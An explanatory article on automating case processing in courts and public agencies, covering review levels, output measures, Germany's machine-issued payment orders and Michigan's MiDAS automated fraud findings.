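# Automated case processing in courts and public agencies: output, human review and staff

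## Kinds of automation, human review and measures of output

Automated case processing uses software to do some or all of a court or public agency's work on a case, such as a claim for an unpaid bill, an application for benefit or an appeal against a refusal. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, received over 4.2 million cases in a year (HMCTS, 2025). Many such cases raise no hard question of law, and somebody just compares a few facts with a rule and sends out a standard letter. This makes them attractive to automate, but one mistake in a program can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

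An automated decision takes legal effect without a person examining the case. Decision support software sorts, summarises, recommends or drafts, but a named person makes the decision. Statutes distinguish the two in different ways, but these definitions are enough to follow a case through an office.

### The stages of a case

For example, a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. She files her claim on a web form, or on paper for a clerk to type in. The agency registers the claim by giving it a number, a file and a place in a queue. An officer then checks her identity, compares the wages she lists with those her employer reported, and finds out whether she resigned or was laid off. The officer decides whether she receives benefit, how much and for how long. The agency sends her a notice with the result, the reasons and the deadline for an appeal. If she appeals,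 another official looks at the case afresh, often after a hearing.

Software can take over work at every stage of a case. A web form can reject a claim that has no date of birth, and a program can recognise the type of document and register it. A computer can match wages against employers' returns in less than a second, but establishing why a claimant left a job may depend on two letters that contradict each other. Where the rule depends only on numbers, a program can compute the decision; elsewhere it can recommend or draft one. It can also produce notices from templates. On appeal, software can transcribe the hearing, summarise the file and draft the ruling. An agency may automate one stage and leave the next entirely to its staff. Speeding up the earlier stage can then move the queue to the later one, because more claims reach the same number of checking officers each day.

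A debt claim in court takes much the same route, except that the claimant can win because the defendant doesn't respond. If the defendant misses a fixed deadline, the court may give a default judgment for the claimant. Nobody has argued against the claim in such a case, so any check on it has to come from the court.

### Rules, scripts, scores and language models

The simplest software applies fixed rules that programmers write in advance, such as "if the claimant earned at least this much last year and the employer confirms the layoff, pay half the weekly wage." The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with access to the code can trace why a claim failed. But a wrong rule, or a sound rule applied to bad data, produces the wrong answer in every case that meets its conditions.

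Robotic process automation is software that operates other programs as a clerk would. It logs in, opens an attachment, copies the case number into the register and clicks "save". It suits offices whose older databases cannot exchange data directly. The script does not assess the merits of a claim. A redesigned screen can stop it or, worse, make it enter data in the wrong field.

Statistical scoring uses patterns in past cases to give a new claim a number, such as a 0.8 probability that it is fraudulent. Officials choose the threshold above which a claim gets attention. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest claimants under suspicion. The score describes how similar claims turned out and is not evidence of what this claimant did.

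A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read documents and write summaries, recommendations and drafts. It can work on a file with two contradictory letters, which fixed rules handle badly. Its mistakes are harder to spot than a script's. A failed script tends to leave an empty field, while a draft with an invented fact or a misread date reads as smoothly as a correct one. A second run on the same file may also produce a different result.

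Agencies often combine these techniques, and the choice of technique does not determine whether a person or the system makes the decision. A ten-line rule can refuse a benefit without human review, while a very capable language model may only propose a text.

### How much a person still checks

Human review is a person's examination of a machine's output on a case, before or after it takes effect. Sign-off is the formal approval that turns a draft into a decision, regardless of how much examination came before it. Sign-off can happen without any review, as when an officer approves a screenful of drafts with a single click.

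Agencies can involve people in automated case processing to four degrees. At the highest, a person approves every case before the decision takes effect. The software then only supports the decision, provided that the person really examines the case. One obstacle to this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that one would have rejected if working alone.

In other agencies, staff review only the cases that the software flags because they trigger a rule or exceed a set score. The software decides the rest by itself. Staff can then focus on cases where the agency expects problems, but the software does not flag errors that nobody foresaw.

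In review by sampling, every decision takes effect at once and staff later examine a random portion. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 3% of them wrong, and its staff re-examine 200. They will find about six errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The other 294 or so errors stand unless the agency looks for them.

Finally, an agency may have a person review a case only if the claimant objects. This costs the agency least, because it leaves the claimant to spot the error, understand the notice and meet the deadline for objecting. Errors in a claimant's favour seldom come to light this way.

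### What the measures count

Throughput is the number of cases completed in a given period. It does not account for case mix, the proportion of easy cases to hard ones, so a court could reach record throughput while doing less work. For the *Michigan Trial Courts Judicial Weighted Caseload Study* (Tallarico, Roth and colleagues, 2025), judges across the state logged their working time for a month. The study scaled the totals up to a year and divided them by the number of filings of each type. A traffic civil infraction took a judge one minute on average, a general civil case in the district courts 10, and a case in the category of capital and juvenile felonies 930. Michigan's courts received about 872,000 of the traffic cases a year and fewer than 3,000 of the felonies, yet on these averages the felonies took roughly three times as much judicial time.

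For this reason, the *Study on Workload Measurement Systems in Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), distinguishes caseload, the number of cases, from workload, all the work a court has to do. The European Commission's *The 2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) also separates uncontested payment orders from disputes between parties. If the two were combined, a country that automated its payment orders could appear to have sped up its contested trials.

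Cases per staff member is throughput divided by the full-time posts that produced it, so it depends heavily on which posts are counted. HMCTS had about 16,200 full-time equivalent staff for its 4.2 million cases, or about 260 cases per post. But those are cases received, not cases completed, and the figure leaves out around 23,000 judicial office holders. They can't simply be added to the staff total, because many are magistrates who sit part-time. HMCTS's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts over 15,000 magistrates. It also lists more than 185 contracts with suppliers, whose employees appear in neither total. Australia's Productivity Commission's *Courts interpretative material* (2022) avoids part of the problem by using separate indicators for judicial officers per finalised case and full-time equivalent staff per finalised case. When Tallarico and colleagues measured the time of probate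 registers in Michigan separately from that of judges, they found fewer minutes per probate case than earlier studies had, a drop that could occur without judges working faster.

The clearance rate is cases completed divided by cases received in the same period. When it is below 100%, the number of pending cases grows. The National Center for State Courts' *Clearance Rates* (2023), a guide for American courts, gives an example with 1,083 incoming cases (812 new, 162 reopened and 109 reactivated after a pause) and 913 outgoing ones (684 judgments, 137 reopened cases closed again and 92 cases placed on inactive status), for a rate of 84%. The guide tells courts to include reopened and inactive cases in both the incoming and outgoing counts or in neither. If this court divided all 913 outgoing cases by its 812 new cases alone, it would report 112%. The 84% rate counts the 92 inactive cases as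 outgoing, although they were not decided.

A clearance rate can also rise with no improvement in the court's work. *Global Measures*, an international handbook of court statistics, gives the example of Serbia, where rates rose between 2010 and 2014 largely because fewer cases came in.

Strictly defined, a backlog is only the part of the pending caseload that has passed a time limit. In the handbook's example, a court has 256 pending criminal appeals, of which 45 are more than 240 days old, so its backlog is 17.6%. A case one day over the limit counts the same in this percentage as a case ten years over it. Backlogs also take longer to clear than dividing their size by the court's usual rate of resolving cases would suggest, because old cases tend to be harder than new ones. The number of pending cases can grow even when courts work quickly. The University of Nicosia's *EU Justice Scoreboard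 2026* (2026) describes Cypriot courts as resolving cases at an impressive rate, but pending civil and commercial disputes rose from about 4 to about 4.5 per 100 inhabitants between 2023 and 2024.

The override rate is the share of the software's outputs that the human reviewer changes or rejects. A rate of 2% may mean that the software is very good or that reviewers have stopped reading, and we can't determine which from the rate alone. The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. To estimate it, someone has to carefully re-examine a sample of cases without deferring to the first result. A misspelt name counts as much as a wrongly refused benefit in this rate unless the agency grades errors by the harm they cause.

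The appeal rate is a poor measure of whether decisions are right, because many people with a good case never appeal and many who do appeal are wrong. A working group of CEPEJ wanted to rename an indicator on appeals so that nobody would read it as a measure of the quality of judges' work. Appeals also distort throughput. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant appeals, the agency records one completed case and the appeal body records another, so a single mistake raises the system's total recorded output. The statistics don't include the hours that the claimant spends on the appeal.

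### Time saved and the daily quota

Whether decision support saves staff time comes down to a short formula:

saving per case = manual time − (checking time + share of outputs rejected × time to redo them)

An agency has to measure manual time before it introduces the software. In Kansas, the National Center for State Courts had clerks in all 105 counties record their work for four weeks and calculated the average time for 24 types of case. Such studies measure the time people spend, which may be less than the work requires. Michigan's judges, for example, told Tallarico and colleagues that they lacked the time to write opinions in business cases, and a panel of judges recommended raising the allowance from 236 minutes to 266.

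In a hypothetical example, an officer takes 30 minutes to decide a claim by hand. When software drafts the decisions, she spends 8 minutes checking each draft and rejects 15% of them, which she then redoes by hand in 30 minutes each. Redoing rejected drafts adds an average of 4.5 minutes per case, so a case now takes 12.5 minutes on average, 17.5 minutes less than before.

The formula makes careless checking look efficient, because the errors the officer misses add no work for the agency until somebody appeals. If she skims each draft for one minute and therefore catches fewer errors, rejecting only 2% of drafts, the apparent saving rises to 28.4 minutes.

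A daily quota has the same effect. With seven hours for casework, our officer can complete about 33 cases a day at 12.5 minutes each. If her manager sets a quota of 60, she has 7 minutes per case. If she still rejects 15% of the drafts, redoing them takes an average of 4.5 minutes per case, which leaves 2.5 minutes for each check, less than a third of what she needs. Each rejection takes her 30 minutes, the time allotted to more than four cases, so the easiest way to meet the quota is to reject fewer drafts. By setting the quota, the manager in effect also sets how thoroughly she reviews them, whatever the written procedure requires.

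Real quotas use the same arithmetic but allow far more time per case. According to CEPEJ, Croatia expects a civil judge in a municipal court to resolve 220 family disputes or 500 payment orders in a year of 220 working days. With eight-hour days, that allows a full day for each family dispute and about three and a half hours for each payment order. Judges who fall short may face disciplinary proceedings, while exceeding the target improves their chances of promotion. CEPEJ warns that judges may respond by taking the easiest cases first, delaying the difficult ones.

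### Losing tasks and losing posts

Displacement can mean that software takes over tasks or that an employer needs fewer posts, and the first does not always lead to the second. If the agency in the example handles 10,000 claims a year, saving 17.5 minutes per claim frees about 2,900 hours, or 1.8 posts at 1,600 hours a year. The agency could use those hours to cut its backlog, spend them on hard cases, leave the next two vacancies unfilled or dismiss two people. Only the last two options reduce the number of posts, although officers lose the task of drafting under all four. Workload formulas can make it look as if losing tasks automatically means losing posts. Michigan's formula multiplies filings by minutes per case and divides by the time a judge has available in a year, so the estimated number of judges needed falls when cases take less time, unless filings rise.

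Agencies can also cut posts for reasons unrelated to software. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, in the same period that the president ordered agency heads to prepare large-scale staff cuts. An agency under that order could have shrunk even if its software saved no time. A fall in headcount after automation is therefore weak evidence that the automation caused it, unless one can show which tasks the software took over and how many hours staff used to spend on them.

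## Payment orders issued by machine in German courts

The German payment-order procedure, or *Mahnverfahren*, gives a creditor an enforceable court order for an unpaid debt without a hearing if the debtor does not object. Computers do most of the processing. The local court in Stuttgart introduced the automated procedure in October 1982 and has since completed about 30 million cases with it, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's statistical office. The other states followed, and automated processing has covered the whole country since January 2009. Twelve central courts handle the applications with the same software.

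Sections 688 to 703d of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) govern the payment order procedure, and section 689 expressly permits machine processing. Most of the orders are automated decisions.

### From application to enforcement order

Suppose a furniture shop wants €400 from a customer who has not paid for a table. The shop enters both parties' names and addresses, the sum and the interest, and picks the type of claim from a numbered catalogue, where 11 is a sales contract and 19 is rent on a home. It also declares that it has delivered the table. The procedure covers only claims for a fixed sum in euros, so the shop could not use it to get the table back. *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2009), a guide by the state justice ministries, tells applicants not to enclose receipts or other evidence, because the court would have to return them unexamined.

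Lawyers and registered debt collectors have had to file applications in machine-readable form since December 2008. Other creditors can use a web form that checks their entries for plausibility, and send the data electronically or print them as a barcode and post the sheet. In Baden-Württemberg, about 3,000 of some 337,000 applications in 2023 came on the old paper form. A clerk needs about seven minutes to type in a paper application, while a scanner reads up to 70 barcode applications a minute.

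The software then checks whether the application is complete and admissible, and calculates the court fee, the lawyer's fee and the interest. If something is missing or inconsistent, the court sends the applicant a query. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the court can refuse an application that does not meet the formal requirements, but it must hear the applicant first. Section 689 sets a target of dealing with incoming applications by the next working day.

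If the application passes, a data centre prints the payment order and puts it in an envelope. Under section 703b, the court's seal replaces a signature. The customer has two weeks from service of the order to pay or object. An objection form comes with the order, but the customer may write a letter instead. She can contest all or part of the sum and doesn't have to give reasons. Under section 694, a late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the enforcement order.

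If the customer does nothing, the shop can apply for that enforcement order, which has the same status as a default judgment. It allows a bailiff to collect the debt and remains enforceable for 30 years. In Stuttgart, an average of 42 days pass between the original application and the enforcement order. The customer then has another two weeks to object before the order becomes final.

An objection to the payment order stops the automated procedure. If either side asks for a trial, the case goes to the court that the shop named in its application. The shop must then explain its claim and offer evidence, and a judge considers for the first time whether the customer owes the €400.

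### Why leaving out the merits makes automation easy

According to the European e-Justice Portal, "the court does not examine whether the claim is also actually justified." The Bundesportal, the federal government's website for public services, tells recipients of a payment order that they must check for themselves whether they owe the money. Until 1977, German courts checked whether the claimant's account, if true, would justify the claim. Parliament dropped that check partly so that computers could handle the procedure.

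The law doesn't require the court to determine whether the debt is owed, so the software doesn't have to interpret a contract or weigh conflicting letters. It has to check whether a date is present and whether a postcode belongs to the court's district, and calculate what 5% interest on €400 comes to over 90 days. Simple fixed rules are enough for these tasks, which is why the procedure worked on the computers of 1982.

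In an older English-language account, Šijanski and Barber write that automated checking considerably improves the quality and accuracy of the procedure. That is plausible for fees, interest and addresses, but automated checking can't establish whether the debtor owes the money, which matters most to her. If a shop billed the wrong customer or forgot that she had paid in cash, its application would look the same as a correct one.

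### Cases per post at the Coburg court

Demand for payment orders rises and falls with unpaid debt. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, received 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, 42% more than at the low point in 2021, according to the state justice ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). Mantseris (2025) reports in *Überschuldungsindex 2025* that the number of cases nationwide rose in 2024 for the second year in a row.

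The best figures on staff come from Bavaria, where one court in Coburg handles all of the state's applications for payment orders. Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, examined the court in its *Jahresbericht 2023*. By 2020, the software processed 90% of applications there without a caseworker.

| Coburg central payment-order court | 2004 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,485,559 | 644,352 |
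| Share on paper | 38.4% | 1.5% |
| Full-time posts | 117.49 | 73.03 |
| Applications per post | 12,644 | 8,823 |
| Staff cost per application | €3.47 | €7.31 |
| Total cost per application | €17.11 | €17.06 |

The posts in the table include managers, administrators and the mail room, which together made up 8.66 posts in 2020. If these are excluded, the court received about 10,000 applications per remaining post. The count leaves out employees of the private data centre that ran the software and printed and mailed the orders. Even so, the figure is far above what manual work could achieve. Croatia's target of 500 payment orders a year is for a single judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

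Applications per post fell by 30% even though automation advanced, because applications dropped by 57% and posts by only 38%. At the 2004 ratio of applications to posts, 51 posts would have been enough in 2020. The audit office concluded that the court had far too many staff.

The Bavarian justice ministry replied that new applications are only part of the work. Because enforcement orders last so long, the court had about 12.5 million old cases on its books in September 2022, and these still lead to requests. When a creditor sells a debt, for example, the buyer needs the court to certify that it may enforce the order. Coburg received 15,828 such requests in 2022 up to early December. Staff have to examine each one and give written reasons for formal decisions, which the parties can appeal.

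This explains some of the staffing, since a court that issues orders by machine accumulates cases that later need a person. But 15,828 requests come to roughly one per post per working day at the 2020 staffing level, and the ministry gave no figure for how long each takes, so it is hard to say how many of the posts the court needed.

According to the audit office's follow-up, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *ORH-Bericht 2023 TNr. 47 Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026), the ministry reported that the court had cut a net 2.0 posts in data entry since 2023 and 1.0 in its IT department, and that a new data-centre contract saves about €800,000 a year. The ministry also argued that electronic messages create extra work because staff must prepare their data and transfer them into the court's software. The auditors found this odd, since a well-designed electronic procedure should pass data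 on with little manual effort. They also noted that the ministry had again given no details on the number of caseworkers.

### What judicial officers still do

Judicial officers called *Rechtspfleger*, who have their own legal training but are not judges, make most of the remaining legal decisions at the payment-order court. They deal with applications that the software cannot settle, and decide on refusals and disputed changes of creditor. They do not normally look at an application before the court enters it into the system.

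They also handle orders that the court must serve abroad, which the 2009 guide excludes from machine processing. In 2021, Coburg had 1,241 of these cases and 8.13 full-time posts working on them, or about 153 cases per post. On average, a judicial officer handled 3.6 cases a day and a member of the support staff 1.1. The ministry pointed to sick leave and changing rules, such as those after Brexit. The auditors still considered the section overstaffed, and the foreign cases are harder, so the gap between 153 and 8,823 cases per post overstates what automation saves.

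### Silence as consent

The procedure depends on treating a debtor's silence as consent. This is often reasonable, since many debtors know they owe the money and have no defence. But others may not respond because they are ill, misunderstand the letter or never see it. The software cannot distinguish these people from those who accept the claim.

Debtors often don't respond to payment orders. Stuttgart's 30 million cases have led to over 20 million enforcement orders, or about two for every three cases. The remaining cases include debts that people paid after the first letter and applications that creditors withdrew, so the share of debtors who objected must be well below a third.

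Statistics on the Verkündungsplattform Bayern, the state's official publication website, give an indirect measure of objections. In 2025, Bavarian courts completed 27,147 civil cases that had begun as payment-order cases, equal to about 4% of the 644,352 applications made in 2020. The count probably covers only local courts. The true objection rate is probably higher, because larger claims go to the regional courts and some creditors give up once the debtor objects. In 6,556 of these cases, the court had already issued an enforcement order. Those debtors had missed the first deadline but still contested the claim, so their initial silence did not mean they accepted it.

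After the second deadline, a debtor has few options left. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, warns that an unfounded claim can become enforceable, and that it then usually no longer matters whether the claim was justified. It advises anyone with doubts to object at once, because they can withdraw the objection later, although this costs somewhat more. A court could also check undefended claims for defects on its own initiative, as the Los Angeles court does with its AI-assisted review of default judgments.

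### Unfair contract terms

EU law limits how far a court can rely on a debtor's failure to object when the debtor is a consumer. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a bank had applied for a payment order over a Spanish car loan of €30,000 at 7.95% interest, with a rate of 29% on late payments. The EU Court of Justice ruled that national law may not stop a court in such a procedure from assessing on its own initiative whether a term is unfair, even if the consumer has not objected. The ruling applies where the court already has the legal and factual information it needs.

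A German payment-order court seldom has that information, because applicants do not send it the contract. On a narrow reading, the ruling therefore does not affect the German procedure. This is an awkward defence of the procedure, because a state could then avoid the duty by not asking for the contract on its application form.

In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), the Court considered a lender's claim based on a promissory note, a signed promise to pay, without the loan contract. Under the Polish rules, borrowers had two weeks to object, and had to set out their defences and evidence and pay three quarters of the court fee. The Court saw a significant risk that consumers would not object. It held that EU law rules out such a procedure if the national court cannot examine the contract terms and the conditions for objecting do not protect the consumer's rights.

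The German procedure does much better on this test. The deadline is equally short, but the debtor can object without hiring a lawyer, giving a reason or paying a court fee. This makes it easier to object, though it does not help a consumer who doesn't realise that a term is unfair and so sees no reason to object.

Germany also excludes some expensive consumer loans from the procedure. Under section 688, a lender cannot use it if the effective annual interest rate was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate when the parties signed the contract. Software can apply this rule because lenders must enter the contract date and the interest rate, but it relies on the lender to state both correctly. Under the 2009 guide, lenders claiming on overdrafts did not have to state a rate. The rule also covers only the price of the loan, not unfair terms in general. It would not have excluded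 the Spanish loan, which had a low ordinary rate and an extreme penalty rate.

A later judgment, *SPV Project 1503* (2022), goes further. It concerned Italian payment orders that had become final because the consumers did not object. The Court ruled that the enforcement court must still be able to examine contract terms that no court has examined. If German courts apply the same reasoning to their enforcement orders, a person will have to do some of the legal work at the enforcement stage that the automated procedure leaves out.

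At Poland's electronic payment-order court in Lublin, which opened in 2010 and takes claims from the whole country, a judge or court officer signs each order electronically. Creditors file online and list their evidence without attaching it. The judge or officer must refuse an order if the claim is clearly unfounded or the alleged facts are doubtful, but has little to examine without the evidence. Unlike borrowers in the promissory-note procedure, debtors in Lublin can object without giving reasons or paying a fee. An objection cancels the order, and since 2020 it has also ended the case, so the creditor must start again in an ordinary court. In the early years, some orders went to old addresses, and debtors first heard of them from a bailiff. Since 2013, creditors have had to give an individual debtor's national identification number, which makes the debtor easier to identify.

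## Automated fraud findings at Michigan's unemployment agency

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated failure to answer a questionnaire in time as proof that a person had deliberately deceived it. Its new $47 million software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), sent the questionnaire to people who had received unemployment benefits when it found discrepancies in their records. Many of the resulting fraud findings were automated. The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from this period and reversed about 70% of them.

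### How the agency came to automate fraud findings

The agency commissioned MiDAS after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years.

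In August 2011, the agency hired the software company FAST Enterprises to adapt a commercial product. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, managed the project and advised on fraud detection. Former claimants later sued both companies, and the federal district court's December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes in detail the system the agency built.

CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because it seemed too harsh on the claimant. It also suggested cutting answers from the fraud questionnaire that led to a finding of no fraud, such as calling the overpayment a mistake. Under CSG's proposal, the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would need a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software, so even this design would have discouraged overrides.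 The agency went further and let the software issue findings by itself.

### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

A case typically began when an employer's data conflicted with a claim. The employer might have reported wages for a period in which the claimant said she had none, or stated that she had quit when she said she had been laid off. MiDAS then generated a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply through their online account, and the rest had 14 days to reply by post. The questionnaire did not state the facts behind the suspicion, and the agency had removed an earlier version's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

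MiDAS decided the case with "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied and FAST programmed. It found fraud if the claimant did not reply. It also found fraud if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she wrote that she had not given false information on purpose. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Bridge Magazine that one form asked people why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, and that ticking "I needed the money" led to a fraud finding. The agency was accusing people of intentional deception, but according to the court, the program could not establish intent.

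The software usually issued its findings at night. It sent two notices with the same title and form number, one explaining the overpayment and the other accusing the claimant of misleading the agency or concealing information. Neither explained why the agency thought she had done so intentionally. In an attached list, the agency demanded repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. She had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

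After 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the full sum with interest. If the claimant did not pay, the system arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to withhold her refund. The agency could then garnish her wages, and it took a quarter of each paycheck in two of the cases that Bridge Magazine described. Collection staff handled the garnishments but had no authority to reconsider a fraud finding. According to a second ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from March 2021, the staff told callers who questioned a finding to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

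Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in that lawsuit, received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said that she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not respond. A year later the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and left its online letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Many others had also stopped seeking benefits by the time the agency examined their claims, because it used MiDAS to examine claims going back as far as 2007.

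### Averaged wages and missing records

Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers often reported wages only quarterly, so the agency spread quarterly wages evenly over 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in early 2014 before his employer laid him off in February, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Averaging made him appear to have earned about $724 every week, including weeks when he drew benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000 and took his federal tax refund of about $8,500, but eventually repaid everything. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaged wages, a method that Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on.

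MiDAS also lacked some of the agency's own records. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article republished by Government Technology, describes internal documents and appeal rulings that the newspaper obtained. They suggest that the agency failed to transfer some data from its 30-year-old mainframe and corrupted or lost other data. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully reported quitting his job in August 2013, but the agency accused him of fraud. At the hearing, its representative confirmed that he had filed the report, and the judge blamed a glitch in MiDAS.

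Another problem was that the agency scanned letters and faxes into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read. When Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed in a form, the system never processed it. A person could therefore give the agency the information it needed and still receive a fraud finding.

In 2017, officials would neither confirm nor deny the import problem, so the number of false findings it caused is unknown, but CSG's reports show that the problem was substantial. In May 2014, two employees were working on converted earnings cases, often without the original documents. By September, tasks inherited from the old system made up 33% of the agency's workload.

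### Layoffs before the launch

According to Bridge Magazine, the agency laid off 400 full-time and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, the year before it installed MiDAS. The agency therefore lost these staff before it knew whether the software worked. The magazine says the computer essentially replaced them. The timing fits that explanation, but a benefit agency also needs fewer staff as a recession ends.

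After the change, the agency recorded more fraud cases with fewer staff, which would usually count as a success, but the number of correct findings per employee may not have risen. Michigan recorded 10,535 unemployment fraud cases in 2012, 7,164 in 2013 and 23,385 in 2014. If 400 people were a third of the workforce, the agency had about 1,200 employees before the layoffs and 800 after. Counting all employees, whatever their job, fraud cases per employee rose from about 9 in 2012 to 29 in 2014. But if 70% of the 2014 findings were wrong, only about 9 of those 29 were right, which is about the same as in 2012 if every finding that year was correct.

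Some of the work also moved to the appeal judges. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that judges had upheld the computer's fraud findings in only 8% of appeals. Agency employees later had to re-examine tens of thousands of cases that the software had already processed.

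### Why the published totals differ

News reports and legal articles about the affair give figures of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. These figures come from different stages of the agency's review, and some are counts of cases while others are counts of people.

| Figure | What it counts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 53,633 | Cases that the system flagged as fraud | December 2016 |
| 22,427 | Automated findings that the agency had reviewed so far | January 2017 |
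| 20,965 | Findings among those 22,427 that the agency reversed (93%) | January 2017 |
| About 40,000 | People with a fraud finding, right or wrong, in about 50,000 cases | February 2017 |
| 62,784 | Findings without an appeal that the agency had reviewed by the end | August 2017 |
| 43,928 | Findings among those 62,784 that the agency reversed (70%) | August 2017 |

Michigan Public's *State review* reported 53,633 flagged cases and a 93% error rate, but the rate covers only the cases the agency had reviewed, which were fewer than half of the total. The figure of 20,000 people falsely accused comes from the 20,965 reversals in this first batch, although one person could have several cases.

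The 40,000 figure comes from *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, a 2017 agency press release, and covers everyone whose case was under review. Later accounts, including Carr's, give it as the number of people wrongly accused. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 law-school case study, reports over 60,000 fraud determinations with a 93% error rate. This seems to combine the total from the final review with the error rate from the first batch. It would imply around 56,000 false findings, about 12,000 more than the agency reversed.

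The best figures are in the agency's final account, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the 62,784 findings, the software had decided 40,195 by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of these. If those 40,195 include the first 22,427 findings, the reversal rate for the remaining automated findings was about 74%, lower than for the first batch. The total of 43,928 reversals, which the Small Business Association of Michigan reported in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, excludes 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals. The agency said the review covered 49,910 people but did not say how many of them it had wrongly accused.

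The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. They may still have owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

### Error rates with and without staff

In May 2017, the agency reported on another group of about 28,000 cases, which the computer had identified but which "had some level of staff involvement" (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). By then it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In its final count, the agency put 22,589 cases in the group that the software had referred to an investigator, and had reversed 44% of them.

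The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff took part (44% against 85%). Some of that difference is probably due to their work. An earlier release, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), says that the cases staff handled included contact with the claimant, which would have given some people a chance to explain. But the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. If it referred cases with more evidence to investigators, or if claimants in that group were more likely to reply, the findings would have been more accurate even without better judgment by staff.

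It is also unclear how much the staff examined. Employees who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led them to the same finding. In one of the *Cahoo* cases, an employee typed in a claimant's handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the fraud issues, which the software closed about four hours later. In another, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the records showed automatic changes seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

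The agency's reasons for the reversals in its May report support the same conclusion. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflected a lack of proof of fraud rather than proof that the claimant was innocent. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something that was not in the file. A phone call before the finding might have revealed it.

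### Warnings, lawsuits and the new law

The agency had reason to stop the automated fraud findings much earlier than it did. Appeal judges described faults in MiDAS in the spring of 2014. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that this recommendation "went unheeded." Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she was unaware of any issues with the system. She had the automated findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor told her that every fraud finding required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make such findings. She disputed this reading of the rules. In January 2017, the state moved her to "special projects."

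That month, according to the Associated Press (2017), Governor Rick Snyder signed a law prohibiting fraud findings without human verification. The agency had been verifying findings this way since August 2015, and the law made the practice mandatory. The requirement prevents a repeat of the overnight findings, but it would help less if staff merely confirmed the result of a faulty rule.

The parties settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in February 2017. The agency agreed to finish reviewing the old findings, send fraud determinations by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

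Compensation took longer. In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before it had dealt with his protest. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. It returned his money, but he also wanted damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process under the state constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. The dissenting justices argued that only the legislature could create such a claim, or that the court should have kept an older, narrower test.

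The parties settled for $20 million, and a court approved the agreement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. The settlement covers about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those whose fraud findings were reversed, and averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Deadlines excluded some people, including one of the original plaintiffs, who had not given notice of his claim within six months of losing his property.

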